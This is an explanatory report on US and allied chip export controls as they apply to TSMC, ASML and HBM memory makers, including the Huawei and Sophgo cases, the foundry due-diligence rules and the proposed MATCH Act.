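A foundry that ignored the rule would face fines of up to twice the value of each illegal transaction, and managers who knowingly broke the law could face prosecution. BIS could also forbid anyone to supply the foundry with American goods, software or services. Its existing machines would keep running for a time, but the foundry would lose access to American spare parts, repairs and software updates, and could not buy the machines for its next generation of chips.

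In 2018 the Commerce Department cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers, accusing it of breaking an earlier settlement over illegal exports. ZTE stopped its main business within weeks. It agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow to have the ban lifted. Fines under the foreign direct product rule have also been large. In 2023 the American disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei with drives made abroad.

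The United States would find it much harder to impose a full ban on TSMC than on ZTE. Nvidia, Apple and AMD have no other manufacturer that could take over most of their advanced orders, so a ban would hurt American companies almost at once. TSMC's dominance gives it some protection against a ban, but little against a fine or the loss of a particular permission. In 2025, for example, the United States withdrew the standing authorisation that let TSMC bring American equipment to its factory in Nanjing, China, and later replaced it with an annual licence.

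### Cutting off Huawei in 2020

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC kept making the chips designed by Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. TSMC had concluded that their American content was below the 25% limit, and the foreign direct product rule did not cover them at the time.

BIS closed this route on 15 May 2020. The new rule covered chips designed by Huawei or its subsidiaries and made by a foreign foundry with American equipment. TSMC stopped accepting new orders from Huawei but could finish and deliver work already in production until 14 September.

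Under the May rule, Huawei could still buy finished chips designed by other companies, such as phone processors from Taiwan's MediaTek. In August 2020 BIS extended the licence requirement to any chip made with the listed American technology, whoever had designed it, if Huawei was a buyer, intermediary or user. BIS granted some licences, including one that allowed Qualcomm to sell 4G phone processors to Huawei.

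Huawei had no comparable manufacturer to turn to. Its revenue fell by nearly 29% in 2021, though part of that drop came from selling its Honor phone brand. TSMC lost far less, even though Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019. Other customers took the capacity, and TSMC's total revenue rose by about a quarter in 2020. TSMC complied so readily partly because it had other customers to replace Huawei.

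### The dies that reached Huawei anyway

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI accelerators, the Ascend 910B, and found a processor die that TSMC had made. TSMC had last knowingly supplied Huawei four years earlier. After establishing that the die matched one ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-equipment company Bitmain, TSMC informed the Commerce Department and stopped shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

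The number of dies can only be estimated. In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million of them and that Huawei held them all. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, put the figure at nearly 3 million. Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies in one package. Allen's sources told him that about three-quarters of these packages worked, so his lower figure gives

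2,000,000 ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 750,000 accelerators

and Heim's gives roughly 1.1 million. Either would be a large supply for a company that American rules had supposedly cut off from TSMC altogether. Huawei could also store the dies and package them later, so stopping production in 2024 did not immediately end their use.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made on its 7-nanometre or more advanced processes. It added Sophgo to the Entity List two months later. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. Because the limit is twice the value of the transactions, a penalty that large would imply transactions worth at least $500 million. TSMC said it was cooperating with the inquiry. During 2025 the department announced no penalty and published no findings, including on how much TSMC should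 have known.

Heim argued that TSMC should not have made an AI design of this kind for a Chinese company, because of the risk that the chips would go to Huawei. TSMC told shareholders in its 2024 annual report that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the final use of its chips. These positions are compatible, since TSMC could have had enough reason to refuse the order even if it could not identify Huawei as the buyer.

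### What a foundry can see

A customer sends the foundry a file of shapes to print on each layer of the chip. The foundry learns the size of the die and how densely its transistors are packed from this file, but it doesn't get a description of the finished product. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that performance is hard to work out from a design file, and that a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the file.

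Packaging is a further difficulty. If the customer has another company package its dies, the foundry doesn't see how many go into one product or whether memory sits beside them. Two dies that are each below a limit can be combined into an accelerator that exceeds it. The customer may also be a shell company, or a real one that resells its chips. TSMC can check the company that places the order, but the chips may be sold several times before they reach the end user.

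From October 2023, foundries had to treat any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit, so a foundry that followed this guidance could still make a controlled chip by mistake. Officials wanted to rely less on customers' descriptions and more on facts that manufacturers could check themselves.

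### The January 2025 presumption

Under the due-diligence rule of January 2025, a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip (16- and 14-nanometre generation or newer) is a controlled data-centre accelerator unless it has an accepted reason to conclude otherwise. Before this rule, a foundry had to stop only if it had evidence of a violation. The new presumption also applies to independent packaging companies.

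One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry or packager multiplies each die's area by the number of transistors the process fits into a square millimetre, then adds up the results for all the dies. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

On a process with 90 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's 7-nanometre generation, a die of 300 square millimetres has

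300 × 90 million = 27 billion transistors

and passes. A product containing two of these dies has 54 billion and fails. A typical phone processor, with around 20 billion, is well under the limit, whereas Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. The count is a crude measure of performance, but a customer can't change it by rewriting a specification sheet.

TSMC or an approved packaging company must confirm how many dies are in the package. TSMC can do this itself if it does the packaging outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries. Otherwise it needs a statement from an approved company. BIS put 24 packaging companies on its first approved list, including ASE, Amkor and Samsung.

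The presumption also doesn't apply if BIS trusts the designer. BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and MediaTek. An approved designer's own classification of a chip is enough to avoid the presumption. A second group, "authorised" designers, are companies based in Taiwan or in countries that the United States considers reliable partners in export control. They can't have a parent in China or another embargoed country, and they must give the foundry information about themselves and their products. Since 13 April 2026 they have also had to apply for full approval, and their authorised status ends 180 days after they apply.

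The foundry reports this information to BIS every quarter. Each report names the authorised designer and lists the products and quantities the foundry sold to it. The foundry also completes a vetting form with questions such as whether the customer seems to be paying too much or has named a freight company as the final destination. If a suspicious answer remains unresolved, the foundry must investigate before it delivers.

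The Bureau of Industry and Security says it put the reporting duty on foundries because very few of them can make these chips, while there are far more designers and packagers. Having a handful of manufacturers collect information on all their customers saves officials a great deal of work. But any mistake a foundry makes carries over into the information officials receive, and the arrangement gives foundries little incentive to look beyond the questions on the form.

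### What changed in November 2026

Under the January 2025 rule, a Chinese designer could still use TSMC's advanced processes if TSMC or an approved packager confirmed that the chip's transistor count was low enough. The National Law Review lists foreign foundries, rented data centres and smuggled chips as the three routes by which Chinese companies still obtained advanced computing power. The rule of 19 November 2026 closed most of the foundry route and also restricted data-centre rentals.

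BIS removed both ways of confirming a low transistor count for designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The D groups include China and many other countries that raise security or weapons concerns for American officials. A foundry must check the designer's location and its parent's separately, so a Chinese company can't escape the restriction by opening an office in Taipei.

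| Designer | January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Foundry may rely on the designer's classification | No change |
| Authorised | Foundry may rely on the designer's classification but must report quarterly | No change |
| Neither, with no link to the listed countries | Foundry or approved packager may confirm a low transistor count | This remains possible |
| Neither, but located in or owned from a listed country | Foundry or approved packager may confirm a low transistor count | Designer generally needs approved or authorised status |

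Companies based in China can't obtain either status. TSMC must therefore treat any Chinese-designed chip of the 16-nanometre generation or newer as a controlled accelerator, even one meant for a phone or a car. A company in Malaysia or Singapore can still apply for approval.

The rule also requires a foundry or packager to get a licence to supply a controlled accelerator to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. The January 2025 rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for its worldwide reach, so BIS needed a new basis after it rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The requirement affects friendly countries too, and Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

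TSMC reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports, citing sources, that the company would halt some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless customers obtained American licences. Most Chinese designers would have to fall back on the 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it knew of the rules and would comply where they applied.

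Other customers may suffer as well. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC was holding shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked their status. Nikkei's source expected delays for many young companies in Asia. Foundries had already worked with the 16- and 14-nanometre limit for almost two years, although Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, describes it as something the new rule introduced. The disruption comes from losing the transistor count as a defence. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports similar worries about Samsung's foundry and South Korea's packaging companies.

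The change makes it harder to repeat what happened with Sophgo. A full-sized accelerator die on the 7-nanometre process would have exceeded the 30-billion-transistor limit anyway, but a Chinese designer could have split it into smaller dies and had a dishonest customer or packager combine them later. Closing that gap means thousands of ordinary chips now need a licence or an approved designer. BIS still depends on TSMC to find out who owns its customers. A shell company with a convincing owner in Taiwan or Europe could qualify for lighter treatment, at least until someone checked its reports.

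The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has threatened consequences for foreigners who help with evasion, including placement on the Entity List or a temporary export ban. In its rule, it also warns that the United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade their standing in the US export-control system. BIS can therefore pressure the foundry's government as well as the foundry.

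### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan has direct legal authority over TSMC, whether or not the company's factories use American tools. Its trade law requires a permit to export strategic goods to certain countries and organisations. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to its own restricted list, nearly five years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. For most of that time, American law restricted TSMC more tightly than Taiwanese law did.

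Taiwan has rarely used chips to pressure other countries in its own disputes. It did so briefly in September 2025, when it announced that chip exports to South Africa would require permits. South Africa had been pressing Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria. Taiwan suspended the measure within two days. The episode suggests that Taiwan has the legal means to act alone but is reluctant to make customers doubt its reliability.

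Taiwan has a stronger interest in where TSMC builds its best factories. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on those factories gives other countries a reason to protect the island from China, an idea often called the "silicon shield". In April 2025 the legislature strengthened the government's power to block or attach conditions to large foreign investments on security grounds. Officials first said that the processes TSMC used abroad had to be at least one generation behind its best in Taiwan, and by the end of 2025 they described the gap as two generations.

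TSMC began large-scale 2-nanometre production in Taiwan in late 2025, while its American factory was making 4-nanometre chips. The American factory was two generations behind, with 3-nanometre chips in between, so the limit required no change at the time. It would start to restrict TSMC if the company moved new processes to the United States faster than it developed their successors. Taiwan also treats leading manufacturing processes as critical to national security and prosecutes people accused of stealing them. The Taiwanese government owns about 6% of TSMC, but it doesn't need the shares to use any of these powers.

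Washington has used tariffs to push chip production toward the United States. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that half of the chips Americans need should come from domestic factories. Taiwan's chief negotiator, Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun, rejected the idea. In January 2026 the two sides agreed that the United States would cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, while Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion there. Taiwan's government would also support up to $250 billion in credit.

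Under the agreement, a company building an American factory can import chips equal to 2.5 times the factory's planned output without paying the special chip duties. Once the factory is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times. A company building a plant designed for 20,000 wafers a month could import 50,000 a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. This rewards TSMC for continuing to build, because a completed plant brings a smaller allowance than one still under construction. Taiwan kept its power to review what TSMC moves abroad, but using that power to stop a factory could now cost Taiwanese exporters money.

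### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory on 15 May 2020, the same day that BIS tightened the rule on Huawei. Large-scale production of 4-nanometre chips started there in late 2024. TSMC has raised its planned American investment from $12 billion to $165 billion, which will cover six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. It expects around 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips to be in Arizona once all six factories are running.

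The move to Arizona adds little to American control over exports. A chip made there comes under American export law directly, so BIS no longer has to prove that an American machine helped to make it, but the foreign direct product rule already gives BIS a veto over the same chip made in Taiwan. The move does give Washington the power to order TSMC to produce something. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a president can require a company in the United States to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. American law offers no such power over factories in Taiwan.

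TSMC must also meet conditions attached to American subsidies. The United States awarded it $6.6 billion in grants for Arizona under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking. Recipients must limit the expansion of their advanced manufacturing in China for ten years. This condition applies to TSMC's business outside Arizona, but Taiwan's own restrictions already left the company little scope to expand advanced production in China.

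An order to the Arizona factory would not by itself produce accelerators. When Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, its dies still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Amkor is building a packaging plant nearby, but expected production to start only in 2028. The factory also relies on processes developed in Taiwan and on experienced Taiwanese engineers.

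Taiwan can therefore withhold the next generation of technology and, for now, packaging, while the United States can direct the wafers already in production. Packaging chips in the United States would end Taiwan's more immediate control over finished accelerators, but Taiwan's influence over future processes will last as long as TSMC develops them at home.

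## ASML: allied control of chipmaking machines

Foundries rely on ASML's EUV machines to make the most advanced accelerators, and ASML can't export one without a licence from the Dutch government. The United States wants to keep these machines, and many older ones, out of China. For most of them, it has had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan, the two main foreign suppliers of chipmaking equipment, to restrict exports. Congress is now close to passing a bill that would set both countries a deadline.

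### Why only ASML makes EUV machines

The wavelength of a lithography machine's light limits how fine a pattern it can print:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on how well the factory controls its process. Before EUV, the finest machines used deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres. The best of these, immersion machines, focus the light through a film of water, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and have an aperture of 0.33. With k at 0.3 for both, the smallest features are

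immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

A factory can print finer patterns with DUV by splitting one layer into several exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of misalignment.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After eleven reflections about 2% is left (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02), so ASML needs a very bright source and almost flawless mirrors. Carl Zeiss, a German company, makes the mirrors. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, developed the source, in which a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into glowing plasma. The laser comes from Trumpf, which is also German.

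ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV over 17 years. Starting in 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped pay for it by buying ASML shares and funding its research. Nikon built EUV prototypes but gave up. A newcomer today would have to match Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer as well as ASML.

These suppliers also give other governments some power over the machines. Germany could withhold mirrors and lasers, and American export law covers the light sources made in San Diego.

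### Why machine controls act slowly

Blocking a shipment of accelerators costs the buyer computing power at once, whereas the loss from a blocked machine grows with every year the machine would have run. Take an imaginary immersion machine that makes 250 exposures an hour and runs 80% of the time:

250 × 24 × 365 × 0.8 ≈ 1.75 million exposures a year

If a wafer needs 40 of these exposures and yields 30 working AI dies, the machine could contribute to about 1.3 million dies a year, alongside the many other machines a factory needs. Lithography machines often run for decades, so a sale that a government later regrets is hard to undo.

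ASML keeps some influence over its lithography machines after delivery because they need regular calibration, software updates and replacement parts. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that yields in Chinese factories would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining its machines. The United States asked the Dutch to stop this maintenance in April 2024. PC Gamer's *The US seeks not just to block China's access* reports that Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies expected at the time that a stop would "inexorably degrade" the machines while their owners struggled to keep them running.

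### From one refused machine to three sets of rules

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which Reuters later identified as SMIC. American officials wanted to stop the delivery but could not do so legally because American parts made up less than 25% of the machine's value. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, reports that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and that the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The licence expired in mid-2019, the Dutch government did not renew it, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

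China could still buy every model of DUV machine. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of equipment to Chinese factories that made logic chips of the 16- and 14-nanometre generation or newer, or advanced memory. It also barred American citizens and residents from supporting those factories without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. The rule hurt American toolmakers most. Lam Research expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023, while its Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling.

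In January 2023, American officials reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan to close that gap. None of the three governments published a text, and each ally wrote its own rules. Japan's rules covered 23 kinds of equipment for cleaning, depositing, heating, etching, printing and inspecting chips, including Nikon's immersion machines. The rules did not name China, but exporters needed a licence for most destinations, with easier terms for 42 friendly countries and territories. The Dutch rules covered ASML's immersion machines from the NXT:2000i upwards, along with some deposition equipment.

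This left out two slightly older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The 1980i can make 7-nanometre chips with repeated exposures. The United States responded by claiming authority over both models if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own licences for them, and BIS handed over their licensing to the Dutch.

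| In force from | Government | New restriction | What China could still buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines | All DUV machines |
| October 2022 | United States | American equipment and staff for advanced Chinese factories | Dutch and Japanese DUV machines and other tools |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 kinds of advanced equipment | Older Japanese equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines | NXT:1970i and 1980i, and DUV machines without immersion |
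| November 2023 | United States | NXT:1970i and 1980i for advanced factories | The same models for other factories |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Dutch licence for the 1970i and 1980i | These two models with a licence; DUV machines without immersion freely |

In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries whose own controls it accepted. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the United States has not substantially updated its equipment controls since then. The largest remaining difference between U.S. and allied controls is in servicing. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam and KLA may not maintain tools in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, still may.

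### What China bought in the meantime

ASML's annual reports show how its sales in China changed. The 2025 and 2026 rows below are calculated by multiplying ASML's total revenue by the percentages in Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*.

| Year | Total sales | Sales to China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €21.2 billion | €2.9 billion | 14% |
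| 2023 | €27.6 billion | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | about €9.5 billion | 29% |
| 2026 (expected) | €44–45 billion | about €9 billion | about 20% |

IO+ puts China's share of ASML's 2025 sales at 33%, probably because it counts only machines and not servicing. China's share has almost halved since 2024, but its spending fell by only about an eighth, because ASML's sales elsewhere grew so fast.

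Chinese customers appear to have rushed to buy ASML's machines in 2023 before Dutch restrictions took full effect. The Dutch government announced in March that it would restrict exports of immersion machines. The rules took effect in September, but ASML could use licences it already held until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter to 46% in the third. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because ASML had a backlog of Chinese orders and could fill more of them when customers elsewhere postponed deliveries.

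Chinese factories kept buying DUV machines after the deadline passed. By one estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, they own 340 or more, over twice as many as at the end of 2023, so at least 170 arrived after the first Dutch DUV restrictions were fully in force. The long notice gave buyers time to stock up on the newest models, but leaving slightly older models on sale probably mattered more. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts Chinese purchases of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion. It also reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion.

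### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would require allies to adopt controls with the same practical effect as American ones. Republicans and Democrats introduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 36 to 8 that month.

The bill would ban sales of immersion machines to any buyer in China and restrict all equipment, parts and support for factories belonging to named companies such as SMIC and Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The committee's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), exempts existing factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies, so TSMC's Nanjing plant could still receive equipment. It also adds Chinese toolmakers to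 the restricted buyers, to deny them foreign components for their own machines.

If allies don't adopt matching rules in time, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies. The House text would give the department a much broader legal basis than the 25% test that failed in 2019. A foreign machine would fall under American law if it contained any controlled American content, or even one chip presumed to come from a production line that uses American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip. Officials could also restrict how toolmakers use essential American components. The text lists DUV light sources, optics and lasers among the parts officials must consider, and Cymer makes DUV light sources in San Diego.

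The Senate version allows 150 days for negotiation and an extension of up to 90, while the House version allows 240 and an extension of up to 60. To get the House extension, the Commerce Department would have to explain how it was preventing China from stockpiling machines. But Chinese buyers have known about the bill since April. If it became law at the end of December 2026 with the Senate's timetable, they would have had about 14 months to buy before any wider American controls took effect, or 17 if negotiations were extended by the full 90 days.

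Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed in early December to attach the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so MATCH will probably become law unless negotiators remove it from the final text.

Eastland also reports that the revised bill would let ASML's engineers maintain restricted machines in China if they had an American licence, whereas earlier drafts would have banned this work. The effect of this concession depends on the licensing policy. Zhang describes a Senate text under which officials would normally refuse such licences, which would be almost the same as a ban. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, rejected the compromise on 4 December, according to Trading Center's *ASML,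 l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. He said the government would look at ways to resist the law if it passed.

### Security, revenue and Chinese substitutes

Supporters of the bill point to what Chinese factories have done with older machines, such as SMIC's use of DUV to make Huawei's AI processors. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China can't make its own chips without foreign tools and probably won't for years. His claim is reasonable for lithography, since Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production use of the leading Chinese immersion machine. American toolmakers also have a commercial complaint, because they lost business that their Dutch and Japanese rivals kept.

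The existing controls already make Chinese production expensive. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that only about 40% of the chips from SMIC's multiple-exposure process work, compared with the usual 80%. An analyst at the broker Bernstein said that Chinese chipmakers could not shrink their designs any further with the tools they have. A ban on new machines would limit how many more factories could use this process, but only after the stockpiles ran out. Withdrawing maintenance would affect the 340 machines already in China, so the December concession weakened the part of the bill that could have affected production soonest.

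Critics doubt that withdrawing maintenance would work as intended. A lithography specialist who uses the pseudonym Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, would probably take over the machines, hire ASML's local staff and study the equipment. Chinese owners could also strip some machines for parts to keep others running, which might preserve some output for years, though copying a machine is much harder than repairing one. If its engineers leave, ASML also loses their view of how customers use its machines.

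ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up Chinese competition. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of China's equipment purchases has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The increase is consistent with his argument but doesn't prove it, because China was subsidising its toolmakers before the controls began and would probably have continued. By contrast, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out. If he is right, continued sales would only postpone the loss, though the delay would still have some value to ASML, which uses the income to pay for research.

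Estimates of the cost to ASML vary widely. According to IO+, Dassen warned that a full servicing ban could reduce ASML's revenue by 14–15%. That would be more than €6 billion of expected 2026 sales, several times the $1 billion to $1.5 billion usually given for its servicing revenue in China. His estimate presumably includes lost sales of new machines that customers would not buy without support. *ASML Aktie* (2026) reports that JPMorgan expects the MATCH Act to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10%. ASML says it won't be able to meet all demand in 2027 and 2028, so buyers elsewhere might take some of the machines China could not, much as other customers took Huawei's place at TSMC. Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials depend on China for a larger share of their revenue.

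The restrictions would also affect ordinary electronics. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household devices, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

The Dutch government shares some of Washington's security concerns but prefers to decide licences case by case. Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that Sjoerdsma told parliament the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could end ASML's business in China. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. European critics also ask why ASML should give up sales of older machines while the United States lets Nvidia apply to sell H200s to China. Some Americans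 object to the deadline for a different reason. The newsletter *amuse on X* argues that President Trump already has enough power to bargain with the Dutch, and that a fixed test of equivalence would stop him from accepting a useful but incomplete offer.

Japan has to weigh the same American pressure against its dependence on Chinese materials. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Tokyo further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. China has already put similar pressure on the Netherlands, blocking exports of Nexperia's chips in 2025 after the Dutch government intervened in that company. In 2026 China also adopted decrees under which foreign companies can face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore be penalised in China if it stopped servicing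 a Chinese customer's machines on American orders, or in the United States if it continued without a licence.

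## Memory, materials and minerals: from few suppliers to many

Three companies make almost all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI accelerators, so the United States could restrict its sale much as it restricted the chips TSMC makes. An accelerator also needs films, glass cloth, gases, power components and metals. Far more companies supply these, and many of the materials come from China or pass through Chinese factories. Most of these suppliers are easy to replace, but a few are almost as hard to replace as ASML.

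### The memory rule of December 2024

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. They thin the DRAM dies, stack eight or twelve of them and connect the layers with thousands of vertical wires. The stack sends data to a processor through many wires at once, so it is much faster than the same dies spread out on a circuit board.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product for the first time. BIS reasoned that a processor can't work at full speed if its memory delivers data too slowly, and that Chinese accelerators relied on imported HBM. The United States could therefore slow Chinese production even when a company such as Huawei already had the processor dies.

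The rule compares a memory product's speed with its size:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A supplier needs a licence if the memory's bandwidth density, its speed in gigabytes a second divided by its area in square millimetres, is above 2. An HBM3E stack, the type in Nvidia's B300, moves about 1,200 gigabytes a second and covers roughly 121 square millimetres, so its density is about 9.9. An ordinary memory chip of similar size moves about 11 gigabytes a second and has a density of about 0.1. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit, so BIS could restrict them all without affecting the memory in phones and laptops. BIS chose density because a limit on speed alone would have let designers use a larger number of smaller stacks at little extra cost.

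SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM in South Korea with American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule applies to them as it does to TSMC. They need an American licence to sell HBM to China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. BIS also changed its definition of advanced DRAM, which it uses to determine which Chinese memory factories can't receive American tools. The old definition depended on the width of the circuit lines, so a factory could have stacked its dies to store more data without falling under the definition.

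The HBM limit covers only memory that is shipped separately. If a processor and HBM are already in one package, the limits on TPP and performance density apply instead. Restricted memory could therefore enter China in a package with a processor weak enough to escape those limits. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that intermediaries had done this with Samsung's HBM, using weak solder to attach it to cheap processors so that Chinese buyers could remove the memory and put it in accelerators.

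### The effect on Samsung and SK Hynix

BIS announced the HBM restriction on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until 31 December to comply. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month, for about $1.4 billion. That is nearly a fifth of the $7.5 billion that Epoch AI gives for worldwide HBM sales in the whole quarter. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the December shipments could have supplied

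7,000,000 ÷ 8 = 875,000 accelerators

before manufacturing losses, although Huawei was not the only buyer. Four weeks' notice was enough for Chinese companies to put off much of the rule's effect.

Samsung had more to lose from the export controls than SK Hynix, which sold most of its HBM to Nvidia. Samsung's newest HBM had not yet passed Nvidia's quality tests, and it relied more on Chinese customers. Worldwide HBM sales fell to about $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Samsung's HBM sales appear to have reached their lowest point in the same quarter, according to a Counterpoint Research analyst quoted in TweakTown's *SK hynix beats Samsung as the world's biggest memory chip supplier*. He said Samsung needed to pass Nvidia's tests and find more customers, but did not mention the export controls. The timing suggests that the controls contributed to the fall,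 but Samsung would probably have lost ground to SK Hynix without them.

Samsung recovered once it had a competitive product. In February 2026 it began large-scale shipments of HBM4, the next generation, and Counterpoint Research found that its share of HBM revenue rose from 21% to 33% in the second quarter. The broker Bernstein estimates that Samsung then overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein inferred both figures from South Korea's regional export statistics, so Samsung's lead is uncertain.

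Washington can also put pressure on both companies through their large memory factories in China. In 2025 it made the supply of American equipment to those factories subject to annual approval, as it did for TSMC's factory in Nanjing.

### Why memory limits accelerator output

American designers soon bought the memory that Chinese customers no longer could, because each new accelerator needed more of it. A B300 has more than twice the 141 gigabytes in an H200. By May 2026 all three suppliers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines.

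SK Hynix and its competitors can move some factory capacity between HBM and ordinary DRAM. When SK Hynix had trouble qualifying its HBM4 in 2026, it shifted some capacity to server and low-power memory. But ordinary DRAM is now scarce too, so making more HBM means giving up other profitable sales. TrendForce found that worldwide DRAM revenue rose by 24.5% in the third quarter of 2026, to $192.6 billion (박 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). It expected contract prices for all DRAM, including HBM, to rise by another 15–20% in the fourth quarter.

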